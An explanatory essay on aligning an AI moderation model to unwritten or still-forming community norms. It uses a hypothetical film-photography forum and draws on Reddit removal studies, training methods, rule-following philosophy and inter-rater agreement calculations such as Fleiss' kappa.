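# Aligning an AI model to an unwritten or still-forming community norm

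## Concepts a community shares without writing them down

Aligning an AI model to a community norm means getting it to judge or behave as the community's standards require. This is harder when nobody has written the standards down, and harder still when members still disagree about what they are. A hypothetical internet forum for film photographers has both problems.

The forum has about 4,000 members and five volunteer moderators. Members publish about 1,000 posts a month, mostly scanned negatives and questions about old cameras, and the moderators estimate that they delete about 50 of them as "low-effort". No rule on the site defines the term, but members mostly know what it means. Moderators will delete a phone snapshot of an unopened box of film, titled "look what came today", before the evening is over, but they leave up a badly underexposed frame if the photographer explains how she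 metered it and asks what went wrong. Regulars who try to define the term usually end up giving examples like these. Recently, members have also begun posting decent scans with captions written by a chatbot. Two of the moderators delete these as low-effort, the other three leave them up, and members argue about it at length. The moderators would like a language model to make a first pass over new posts.

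### Unwritten norms and unfinished ones

A *norm* is a standard of acceptable behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and enforce through *sanctions*. A sanction is any response that penalises a breach, from deleting a post to leaving it without a reply. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) call a behaviour normative when a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it and people maintain that pattern because of precedent. They add that a sanction often matters most to people other than its target. A newcomer to the forum who sees three box-of-film posts deleted can learn that such posts are unwelcome without losing one of her own.

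An *unwritten norm* is one that a group enforces although no agreed text states it. Such norms are ordinary, and the philosophers Setman and Kelly (2020) give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* compares a system of norms to a grammar, which also separates the acceptable from the unacceptable and which nobody designed. The comparison suits the forum well because native speakers reject a bad sentence at once but often cannot state the rule it breaks.

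"Unwritten" covers more than what Leibo and colleagues call "implicit". They reserve that word for norms that a community cannot put into standard words, such as conversational distance or the right size of a tip. An unwritten norm may be like that, or it may be something a moderator could easily write down but hasn't. Nobody on the forum knows yet which kind "low-effort" is. Writing the norm down might not settle things either, because practice can drift away from the text. Leibo and colleagues describe a road where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour and the unwritten norm is 75.

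The chatbot captions raise a different problem. A *forming norm* is a standard on which members have not yet converged, so some cases have no settled answer. Real communities are still forming norms about AI content. *AI Rules?* (2024) crawled more than 300,000 subreddits, the member-run communities that make up the discussion site Reddit, in July 2023 and again in November 2024. It found that the number with rules on AI content had more than doubled. This increase doesn't show that members agree, because moderators can quickly write a rule that their members still dispute.

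In both situations, the model's builder has no adequate document to provide. The box of film is a *settled case*, one on which members largely agree, so there is a right answer and better data should help the model reach it. The chatbot caption is a *contested case*, one on which members divide. More data about it will only show more precisely how they divide, and a model that must output "keep" or "delete" will favor one side of a dispute the members haven't resolved.

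### What Reddit's moderators remove

The forum's deletions may reflect the moods of five people rather than any standard. The best evidence that such standards exist, and that outsiders can measure them, comes from Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), who looked for them in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* using comments that Reddit's moderators had deleted. From May 2016 to March 2017, they recorded comments as users posted them, checked them 24 hours later, and selected those whose text Reddit had replaced with its mark for removal by moderators. (Comments that users delete themselves carry a different mark.) They excluded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove those along with the parent. After they also dropped small and non-English subreddits, they had 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 subreddits.

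For each subreddit they then trained a *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories, to tell its removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up. They ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether the moderators of one subreddit would have deleted a comment posted in another, which no log records. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, which produced six clusters of between 3 and 43 subreddits and left four subreddits on their own. Within each cluster, software sorted by topic the comments that the classifiers agreed would be removed. Three annotators then read ten comments from each topic and named the norm they seemed to break.

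Eight norms held across nearly all of Reddit. They forbid personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and criticism of the moderators. Another 21 held only in some clusters of subreddits. On r/videos and a number of other subreddits, for example, a comment that says only "thank you" breaks a norm, presumably because it adds nothing for other readers. Fifteen more belonged to subreddits outside any cluster. r/askscience removes explanations at the level of high-school science, and r/AskReddit removes comments that rely on Wikipedia links, though it has no written rule against them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues report that far more of the norms they found were unwritten than written. A model that followed only general norms of politeness would judge the slurs correctly but misjudge the thank-you comments.

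The classifiers' average F1 on these standards, a score that combines the share of removals caught with the share of flags that are right, was 71.4%. That is clearly better than chance, but the researchers measured it on data in which half the comments were removals. A classifier that catches 71% of the posts it should and wrongly flags 29% of the rest would get about that score on balanced data. In the forum's month of 1,000 posts, 50 of them low-effort, it would catch about 36 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 276 good posts, so roughly one flag in nine would be right. A machine can therefore detect a pattern left by the hidden standards, but these classifiers were far from able to enforce those standards.

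There are other reasons for caution. The annotators could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they read. They were outsiders and saw the comments without the surrounding conversations. The data included no pictures, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to repeat the exercise on a photography forum. Removals also record what moderators do, which may differ from what members expect of one another. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) studied the same removals alongside roughly as many ordinary comments. They found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word "mod". This enforcement is consistent, but it is hard to believe that all the members would call it a norm of theirs.

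Kim and colleagues also tried giving a language model the official rules. ChatGPT predicted removals with an average F1 of 0.70 when told only the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when given the rules. BERT, an older and much smaller language model that the researchers trained on each subreddit's own removals, reached 0.81. The rules did help on r/fantasyfootball, where they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but BERT scored 0.82 there. The comparison is imperfect because one prompt asked whether moderators would delete the comment and the other asked whether the rules prohibited it. A current model might also apply the rules more accurately. Even so, the removal records seem to contain a good deal of information that the rules leave out. Researchers have started to plan for this. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction,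 collected their 42 written rules and separately assembled the unwritten norms from signals within the communities and from earlier research.

### What each training method needs in advance

Classifiers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI are three of the main established ways to give a model a standard. All three start from material that somebody must supply.

To build a classifier, someone collects examples, labels each with the right category, and adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. The model can then sort items it has never seen. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2021), in *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*, trained a classifier to spot vandalism in edits to Wikipedia, and they state that the community must provide a set of actions already labelled as violations. The model caught 63.8% of the vandalism,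 and 78.1% of its flags were correct. Both figures depend on labels from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where at least three workers judged each edit. The classifier therefore learned those workers' idea of vandalism.

The forum's log of deletions is one form of *acceptance data*, the records of what a community kept, answered, upvoted or removed. The log could supply labels, but it gives no reasons, so a low-effort post looks the same in it as spam or an insult. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) had the same problem with over two million removed comments. Nothing in the data showed what was wrong with any of them, and the researchers had to label more than 40,000 by type afterwards. The posts that stayed up are even worse evidence, since a post may survive because it is acceptable or because no moderator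 got round to it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that Reddit's moderators removed only one in twenty of the comments that broke common norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that did much to make chat assistants usable, needs comparisons. As Stanczak, Meade and colleagues explain in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), the language model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

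P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Nobody on the forum has ever compared two posts to judge which showed more effort. Upvotes are a poor substitute because they go to pretty pictures. The builder could collect comparisons, but would first have to decide whom to ask, and contested cases would still be a problem. Suppose members split evenly between a post with a chatbot caption and one with a clumsy caption by its author. The formula can only fit an even split by giving both posts the same score, as it would if every member thought them equally good, so the reward doesn't show that members disagreed.

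Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, needs written principles. The model drafts an answer, checks it against a principle and rewrites it, and the builders train the model on the rewritten versions. In a later stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices replace many of the human ones in the reinforcement learning. This saves a great deal of labelling, provided somebody can write the principles. The forum's only candidate is "no low-effort posts". A model will interpret that phrase by what "low-effort" means across the text it learned from, and may well remove a superb darkroom print because it has no caption, which the moderators would never do.

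### What the forum's builder has to decide

The builder must make decisions and gather material before training anything. The order matters because an early mistake affects every later step.

1. What is the *target*, the thing the model is supposed to match: the moderators' practice, the members' own judgements, or what members would agree on after discussion?
2. How far do members agree, and on which posts?
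3. What can the builder learn from the posts that the forum kept, answered or deleted, given that moderators never looked at some of them?
4. Could the model pick up the standard as a newcomer does, from watching which posts draw sanctions?
5. Can the moderators turn the cases they have decided into a written rule, and what would the rule miss?
6. What should the model do with a chatbot caption while the argument is still going on?
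7. How will anybody notice when the forum's standard has moved and the model's has not?
8. Who may inspect the model's standard, dispute it, change it, and undo a change that turns out badly?
9. Whose verdict, on which posts, would show that the model is aligned with the forum?

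## Choosing what the model is supposed to match

A newcomer to the photography forum gets her first roll of film back from the lab with no pictures on it. She posts a phone photo of the blank strip with the title "what happened??" and no other text. The right decision for a model that enforces the ban on low-effort posts depends on what the builder wants the model to match.

To the moderators, this post looks like any other careless snapshot, and they removed nine of the ten like it that appeared last year. The builder then shows the post to 100 members, one at a time, and 70 of them would keep it, mostly because they once ruined a roll themselves. Finally, a dozen members and two moderators discuss it. One of them, who repairs cameras, points out that nobody can answer the question as it stands. If the frame numbers along the edge of the film are visible, the lab developed it properly and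 the film probably never moved through the camera. If the edge is blank too, something probably went wrong in the developing. The group agrees that moderators should hold such posts, ask for a picture of the edge, and delete them only if no reply comes within two days.

The forum's practice is to delete the post, its members think it should be kept, and the discussion ends with a decision to hold it. A builder could defend choosing any of these three outcomes as the model's target.

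### The case for each target

Moderation practice has the best claim to be the norm in force, because a norm needs sanctions and deletion is the sanction a newcomer will meet. Practice also leaves records, so a builder can start work immediately. Density-based learning relies on this target, treating a post as acceptable when it resembles what the community has kept. But a model trained to copy moderators also copies their bad habits, such as the near-automatic removal of comments containing the word "mod" on some subreddits.

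Asking members about particular posts brings in the other 3,995 people whose expectations make up the norm. It also covers posts that no moderator ever looked at. But the answers depend on how the question is worded. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues asked some people whether an outfit in a picture had short sleeves, and others whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less willing to say that it broke the rule. The forum's builder might therefore get more yeses to "is this low-effort?" than to "does this break the rule against low-effort posts?", though the second question is closer to the model's job. Members who glance at a post for ten seconds also don't know what the camera repairer knows.

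Discussion can bring that knowledge in. It can also produce an answer that was not among the options, as it did with the blank roll. People may also be more willing to uphold a decision if they accept how the group reached it. Hadfield's team asked Turkana people in Kenya whether they would help to enforce a ruling by their elders. Respondents felt less obliged to help if the elders had not announced the meeting in all the villages, which their rules require. The team was still analysing this fieldwork when she described it, and a Kenyan village is very different from a hobby forum, but the result is a reason to take open discussion seriously. PolicyCraft, a tool that lets members argue over cases and draft rules together, aims at this target.

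Members may still disagree after discussion. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) objects to the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics. It points to disagreements that persist despite more education and more time to think. The paper acknowledges that better information can resolve some disputes. The blank roll was one of those, since a single fact about film changed the whole group's view. For disputes that come from incompatible values, the paper recommends managing the conflict instead of waiting for agreement. If the argument over chatbot captions is of that kind, "what members would accept after discussion" describes nothing the model could match. Because the phrase says "would accept", a builder may also be tempted to imagine the discussion instead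 of holding it, and builders who do this tend to reach the conclusion they wanted.

### Why examples do not fix the concept

Whichever target the builder picks, the evidence about it is a finite list of cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that no such list determines how to continue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates this with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Someone following the rule "add 2" should continue with 12, 14, 16, but the five numbers also fit other rules, some of which give different next numbers.

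Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57; otherwise 5

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus, so the sceptic says that 5 is the answer consistent with how you have used "plus" in the past. Kripke agrees that this is wild, but asks what fact about you makes it false.

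The same thing happens with deletions. Suppose posts differ in only five yes-or-no respects: whether the picture came from a phone, whether it has a caption, whether the poster asks a question, whether she names her equipment and whether she is new. That gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of post. If the log covers 20 of them, and the moderators treated each of those kinds consistently, the other 12 could each still go either way, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules fit the log exactly. More data would fill some of the gaps, but real posts differ in far more than five respects, and new ones can appear. When members start using chatbots to write captions, for example, the number of kinds doubles to 64.

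Kripke's sceptical argument applies even if you remember everything you have ever done and thought, so on his account the problem is more than a shortage of data. Even if the moderators remembered every deletion perfectly, nothing in those deletions would settle whether "low-effort" already covered a chatbot's caption. A definition in their heads would not settle it either, because a phrase such as "adds nothing for other readers" also needs interpreting, and someone could interpret it in a deviant way.

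Kripke has two objections to defining the norm as whatever the moderators are disposed to delete. First, people have dispositions about only a limited range of cases, so the sceptic can place the deviation beyond that range. Second, a disposition is a fact about what people will do, whereas a rule is about what they ought to do. Philosophers still dispute both objections, but the second matters for the practice target. If the norm is just what the moderators do, a moderator who deletes a good post at two in the morning has made no mistake, and it makes no sense for her to restore it the next day and apologise. Moderators do restore posts, so they evidently hold themselves to a standard other than their own behaviour.

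### Correction by other people

Human learners face the same gap, yet newcomers do learn what a forum expects. According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), Wittgenstein's explanation is that people learn to go on in the same way through examples, correction, habit and shared practices. Kripke bases his own solution on agreement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, members of a community may say that someone means plus by "plus" if they see, in enough cases, that her answers agree with theirs.

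A newcomer who has decided that the forum bans phone pictures will report one of a beautifully repaired shutter, and a moderator will tell her that it is fine. If she had not seen that kind of post before, the reply halves the number of rules that fit her experience. Many rules still fit, and no finite number of corrections could logically narrow them to one. She learns the norm in practice because someone is there to object when she next gets it wrong.

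This reply carries over to a model only in part. Training resembles correction, since each labelled post pushes the model towards the moderators' decision, and for common kinds of post the model has had more of this than any newcomer. But after release the corrections stop unless somebody arranges for them to continue. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) argues that a continuing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a test only compares a model with a fixed record of judgements about fixed cases. In the paper's addition experiments, models that were almost perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on collapsed on longer ones, and six published remedies helped but did not eliminate the collapse.

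The comparison with addition is rather harsh, because a large language model has read a great deal of human argument about effort and courtesy and so doesn't treat the 4,096 rules as equally likely. It will often guess as a person would about kinds of post that aren't in the log. But these guesses are harder to check than a longer sum, because anyone can compute the sum, while only the forum can say whether a guess was right. If nobody checks, the model may go on applying a quus-like rule for months.

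*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that a machine producing the right pattern isn't following a rule unless others can evaluate and correct it within a shared practice. The builder doesn't need to settle that, because either way the practical remedy is to put the model back among people who correct it. Hadfield suggests that a model could ask what a group would think of an action, or quickly assemble "a little jury". On the forum, that might mean sending unfamiliar kinds of post to a moderator and feeding her decisions back to the model.

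The model would still have to learn from the correction. *NormGym* (2026) tested models as newcomers to a group of agents, where they had to work out the group's norm while doing a task. Claude Opus 5 both did the task and kept to the norm in 55.3% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was finding out what the norm was, since its score rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

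### Unsettled edges and permanent disputes

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a similar problem in written rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because whoever made the rule never thought about toy cars. Hart called this *open texture*, meaning that a general term has a core of settled cases and an edge of unclear ones. He thought that teaching by example left the same uncertainty. A boy who sees his father take off his hat in church may wonder whether it matters which hand he uses.

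Suppose the forum's software adds polls, and a member posts one that reads only "Kodak or Ilford?". A box of film is in the core of "low-effort", but this poll is at the edge, and quite possibly no member has a view on it. On Hart's account, there is no existing answer for a model to discover. Somebody has to choose, after thinking about what the rule is for and what the forum would lose either way. A classifier will still return a score for the poll, perhaps a confident one, and if the forum acts on that score, it has in effect let the model make a new rule. Open texture is therefore a reason for the builder to let the model decide core cases and to pass edge cases to people with the authority to choose.

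That remedy assumes that a decision will settle the matter, but it usually doesn't for what the philosopher W. B. Gallie in 1956 called *essentially contested* concepts, such as art and democracy. People use these concepts to praise or criticise. Each concept has several parts, and people know that others weigh those parts differently. They keep arguing because each side has real reasons. If a court ruled that a urinal is art for customs purposes, critics would still argue about whether it is art.

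"Low-effort" has some of these features. It is a criticism, and it combines the work that went into the picture with the thought that went into the post. For most posts the two go together, but a careful scan with a chatbot's caption has only the first. Members who care most about craft will vote to keep it, while those who care most about conversation will vote to delete it. If the concept is contested in Gallie's sense, an average of their votes would misrepresent both groups. It would be more honest for the model to describe the disagreement, reporting that the post passes on craft and fails on conversation. If the forum must have one answer, the model should apply whatever interim rule the moderators have adopted and label it as an interim rule, not as the real meaning of "low-effort".

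Many arguments about new technology end once people get used to it, though, so it would be a mistake to apply Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts too early. An argument that has lasted two months may just mean that a norm is still forming. Nobody can tell from a single survey whether the disagreement will last. The builder would need to see whether members are still divided after they have shared the relevant facts and heard each other's reasons.

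### Norms as equilibria and as precedents

Hart and Gallie wrote about concepts, while Hadfield writes about the groups that use them and challenges the idea that there is a fixed thing to match. She says developers tend to treat human values as a ground truth that they can put into a machine. She thinks values are "the equilibrium", a feature of how members of a group interact. An equilibrium is a pattern that each person has reason to keep up as long as the others do.

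Suppose that a member who reports a post gains 1 point of satisfaction if the others back her up and loses 2 points of standing if they don't. If she thinks they will back her with probability p, her expected gain is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Two forums whose members have the same tastes can therefore behave differently, with everybody reporting box-of-film posts in the forum where everybody expects support, and nobody reporting them in the forum where nobody does. A survey of what members like would give identical results in both forums, although only one has the norm, so the builder also has to ask what members expect of one another. The model's visible deletions change those expectations, so the model helps shape the norm it is supposed to match.

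Leibo and colleagues, in their 2024 theory of appropriateness, agree that norms exist in patterns of sanctioning but give a different account of why people follow them. On their theory, people mostly don't calculate. They complete a pattern, much as a language model does, by answering a question such as "what does a person like me do here?" from what they remember. A pattern is a convention if people reproduce it because of precedent, and the theory has a test for that. Let a be an action, o the situation, m the person's memory, and m′ the same memory with the precedents for a replaced by some other action. Then a person is sensitive to convention only if

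P(a | o, m′) < P(a | o, m)

so that someone whose every memory of "hello" became a memory of another word would start greeting people with that word. Sensitivity to sanctions has the same form, except that m′ now differs from m by adding disapproval to at least one remembered instance of a. A builder could run this test on a language model by adding a deletion notice to one of the example posts in its prompt and seeing whether it becomes less willing to allow similar posts.

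The account suits implicit norms such as conversational distance. It explains how a moderator can recognise a low-effort post at once and still fail to define one, since she is matching the post against long experience rather than a rule. It also offers some hope for a model, because Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by watching it sanction people. The newcomers must recognise which actions are sanctions and must already complete patterns much as the group does. Even people can fail to recognise sanctions. An anthropologist living with Inuit hosts repeatedly missed their warnings about showing emotion in public, and the hosts had to use stronger and stronger ones. A model could easily miss the sanction on a forum where regulars show disapproval by not replying.

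Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) disagree with equilibrium accounts partly over method. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, they class Hadfield's earlier work with Barry Weingast as rational-choice theory and object that such theories need the modeller to supply the payoffs. The calculation above has that weakness. If an unsupported report means losing 1 point instead of 2, the threshold falls from two-thirds to a half, and nobody has measured the actual loss. Their own case is that pattern completion explains the same facts with fewer assumptions, but they have not shown that it predicts behaviour better. The two views are compatible enough for the forum's builder to use both. The equilibrium view is a reason to measure expectations, and the theory of appropriateness is a reason to show the model sanctions along with posts.

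### Whether the norm is any good

Neither theory gives a model grounds for rejecting a norm that the community enforces. Leibo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that sanctions can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. A model that matched the moderators who removed criticism of themselves would be appropriate by that subreddit's standards, at least if the subreddit's members had come to join in.

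Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to two common ways of giving values to a machine. Preferences record that somebody chose A over B but not why, so a considered view looks the same as an impulse or a response to pressure. Plain text, such as a list of principles, leaves the model to work out what the words require in each new case. Their example is a moderation system that enforces a rule against slurs so rigidly that it bans members of a minority who use one about themselves with pride. They propose "thick models of value", which would store a norm together with its reasons and its connection to what people do.

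One of their suggestions is to accept a value or norm only if it is a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" over another. They don't list good norms. An improvement might correct an error or omission in the old standard, explain when each of two conflicting values should win, or let the group reach a better equilibrium. Holding the blank-roll post would pass because it allows for the possibility that the question had an answer, which the practice of deleting ignored, and still removes posts whose authors never come back.

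The best evidence that people can make such comparisons comes from a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which Edelman and colleagues describe as a case study. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to. In one example, a Christian girl asks a chatbot about abortion. Some participants first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, but on reflection they cared about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and the method combines those judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is high for such a divisive subject, but the figure measures acceptance of the procedure, and a model trained on the winning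 values might still behave badly.

Edelman and colleagues call the approach mostly theoretical. Even with more engineering, somebody would still have to judge what counts as an improvement. They leave that judgement to the people concerned, who disagree about chatbot captions. A model that made the judgement for them could override a norm just because it failed to identify the norm's purpose, which is a serious risk when nobody has written that purpose down. It seems safer for the members to apply the test than for the model to do so. The model could report that a practice appears to have no reason behind it, or that members' judgements contradict it, and leave the forum to decide.

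The builder can therefore match practice where the three targets agree, as they do on the box of film, and show the moderators any cases where the targets differ. If the moderators adopt the hold-and-ask rule for blank rolls, practice will match the discussion, and the nine deletions in last year's log will be examples of what the model should no longer do.

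## Finding out how far members agree

The forum's builder has to know which posts are like the box of film and which are like the blank roll in order to use practice as the target only where the three targets coincide. The moderators can't tell, because they hear mostly from members who complain, but a small survey can give a better answer. Members judge a set of posts separately, say what they think other members expect, discuss the posts that divide them, and then vote on those posts again.

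### Choosing the posts and the voters

The builder should sample posts from several groups rather than at random from the whole forum: ordinary deletions, ordinary posts that stayed up, posts that one moderator deleted and another restored, posts that members reported but moderators kept, and kinds of post that the forum has seen only once or twice. About 50 of the forum's 1,000 monthly posts are low-effort, so 100 random posts would include about five of them and perhaps no chatbot captions. Sampling by group deliberately overrepresents hard cases. It will show where members disagree, but not how common disagreement is in a normal month unless the builder weights each group by its real size.

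The builder needs to choose voters with the same care, since the keenest regulars will answer first. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a 2026 paper on how communities regard slurs that their own members have reclaimed, treats disagreement between labellers as a reflection of their social position rather than as noise. On the forum, newcomers may judge a beginner's question differently from people who have answered it many times. If the builder records how long each voter has been a member, she can check whether newer and long-standing members vote differently.

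Each member should vote before seeing anyone else's vote, and should be able to mark a vote as unsure. A few posts should appear twice, some days apart. If a member votes differently the second time, some of the disagreement in the survey probably comes from carelessness.

### What members think other members expect

Private opinions are only part of a norm. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they hold both an *empirical expectation*, which is a belief about what other people do, and a *normative expectation*, which is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. Both differ from a *personal normative belief*, which is a person's own view of what people ought to do. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a social norm in this sense,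 because people would do it whatever their neighbours did.

What people expect others in their group to think can differ from what those others privately think. Bicchieri notes that people tend to act on what they think their group believes, even when they are personally indifferent or opposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases like this, in which most people privately reject a norm and wrongly think that the others support it.

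The builder can check whether members misjudge each other's views by asking two further questions about each post: "Out of ten members, how many would say that moderators should delete this?" and "How often do members post things like this?" Suppose the post is a phone picture of someone's shelf of cameras. Two members in ten would delete it, but members guess, on average, that eight in ten would. Members will then avoid posting their shelves, and may report those who do, although few of them mind. A model trained on reports would enforce the norm strictly, while one trained on private votes would not learn that the norm exists. The moderators should see both numbers before anyone chooses which data to train on, and publishing the numbers might be enough to end the norm.

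Records of behaviour can hide such a norm completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a report on the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer would have seen very little sharing, even though a norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. Similarly, if members never post their shelves, the forum's log can't show whether they have a norm about shelves.

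The guesses are also useful for chatbot captions. Nearly everyone will guess nine or ten for the box of film. If the guesses for a chatbot caption range from one to nine, members don't know what to expect of one another, as would happen if the norm were still forming.

### Fleiss' kappa on four posts

Suppose that ten members judge four posts and vote as follows.

| Post | Votes for "low effort" | Pairs of members who agree, out of 45 |
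|---|---|---|
| Box of film, "look what came today" | 10 | 45 |
| Screenshot of film prices, titled "ouch" | 9 | 36 |
| Careful scan with a chatbot's caption | 5 | 20 |
| Underexposed frame with a question about metering | 1 | 36 |

*Fleiss' kappa* is a standard measure of how far several people agree beyond what chance would produce. The calculation starts by counting the pairs of members who agree. Ten members form 45 pairs, and on the box of film all 45 agree. On the screenshot, the nine who voted "low effort" form 36 agreeing pairs. On the chatbot caption, the two groups of five form 10 agreeing pairs each, or 20 in total. On the underexposed frame, nine voted that the post is fine, which again gives 36. Altogether 137 of the 180 pairs agree, so the observed agreement is 137/180 = 0.761.

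Some of that would happen by luck. Members cast 25 of their 40 votes, or 62.5%, for "low effort". If they had voted at random with that probability, two of them would both have said "low effort" with probability 0.625² and both said "acceptable" with probability 0.375². The agreement to expect from chance is therefore 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.531. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the members actually covered:

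κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.761 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck.

The correction can be large. For *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two people judged whether an existing fact-checking note also applied to a new post. They agreed on 74.2% of 186 pairs of note and post, which sounds respectable. But each had called about three-quarters of the pairs applicable, so luck alone would have produced agreement of about 63%, and kappa was only 0.297. (This was Cohen's kappa, a version for two raters that uses each one's own voting rate.)

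If the builder leaves out the chatbot caption, 117 of 135 pairs agree, or 0.867. Members then cast 20 of 30 votes for "low effort", so chance agreement is 0.556, and kappa rises to (0.867 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.70. Leaving out the most disputed post is bound to raise the observed agreement, so the size of the rise in kappa is more informative than the fact that it rose. In a hypothetical forum where the four posts get 9, 9, 2 and 1 votes for "low effort", 137 of 180 pairs again agree, and kappa is 0.52, almost the same as before. But every post there has a clear majority and only one or two dissenters, and leaving out the most disputed one raises kappa only to 0.57.

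So a kappa of about 0.5 can mean mild disagreement on every post, or strong agreement on most posts with disagreement concentrated on one. The photography forum is an example of the second, since its members nearly all agree on three posts and a single post accounts for most of the disagreement. The builder should report the votes for each kind of post as well as kappa, because she could not have seen this pattern from kappa alone.

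Four posts can only illustrate the arithmetic. A second evenly split post would lower kappa to 0.37, so the figure depends heavily on which posts the builder included. A real survey would need a hundred or more posts, and its kappa would still describe only the sample, not the whole forum. On a random sample in which members cast 5% of their votes for "low effort", chance agreement would be 0.905, and members who agreed 95% of the time would have a kappa of just 0.47. Because kappa depends on the sample, comparisons with other studies are rough. *VideoNorms* (2025) reports kappas between 0.59 and 0.76, depending on the series, for three annotators judging norms in clips from American and Chinese television series.

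Some published agreement figures also come from data that researchers have already filtered. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether language models know how widely a cultural norm applies, all three annotators agreed on 97.4% of the norms. But the researchers had first dropped every norm unless at least two annotators accepted its proposed label. They released every vote and marked the 85 norms with a two-to-one split as near the boundary. The forum's builder should do at least that much, since the split posts are the ones she most needs to understand.

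### What can lie behind a split vote

A five-to-five vote may have several causes, and only some of them show that the norm is unsettled. The two annotators in *Community Notes Across Platforms* disagreed on 48 pairs in the set just described. In 13 of these, an annotator had misread the post or missed a word. In 14, they differed over whether the post made a factual claim. The other 21 involved some ambiguity or a difference in background knowledge. Two unclear notes accounted for half of the 48 disagreements.

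Sometimes people use the same standard but apply it more or less strictly. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) had two annotators mark passages in French court decisions that relied on a law without citing it. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 passages, and one said yes to 67% while the other said yes to 50%. A third expert decided the disputed passages and answered no to 92.6% of them. The paper compares these passages to the unclear edge that Hart described around a legal concept. That seems right for many of them, but since the third expert answered no so consistently, some of the disagreement may just come from one annotator being more willing to say yes. On the forum, the builder can spot a strict voter by checking whether she votes "low effort" more often than others on every kind of post.

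In other cases voters use different standards. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) asked native Arabic speakers to rate chatbot answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5, then examined the 50 most disputed answers, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. In almost every case, both sides gave a coherent reason but applied incompatible criteria, for example about whether God creates evil. The researchers attributed one of the splits to an annotator's mistake. Averaging the ratings would not have distinguished this mistake from a real disagreement, and the researchers could do so only because annotators had written down their reasons.

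Disagreement of this kind tends to be about which of two similar categories applies. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in its test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. A majority vote would give each of those posts a single label, with no record of the disagreement.

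*ToxiREX* (2026), which collects judgements about why a comment is toxic, sorts disagreements in a way the forum could borrow. Some are plain errors, some are only apparent because both answers are correct, some follow from an earlier disagreement, and the rest are those the researchers couldn't reduce to any of these. As an example of the third kind, two members who disagree about whether a chatbot wrote a caption will also disagree about whether to delete it, but they need to discuss only the first question. The researchers often found the categories hard to apply, so the forum's builder should expect to ask the voters what they meant.

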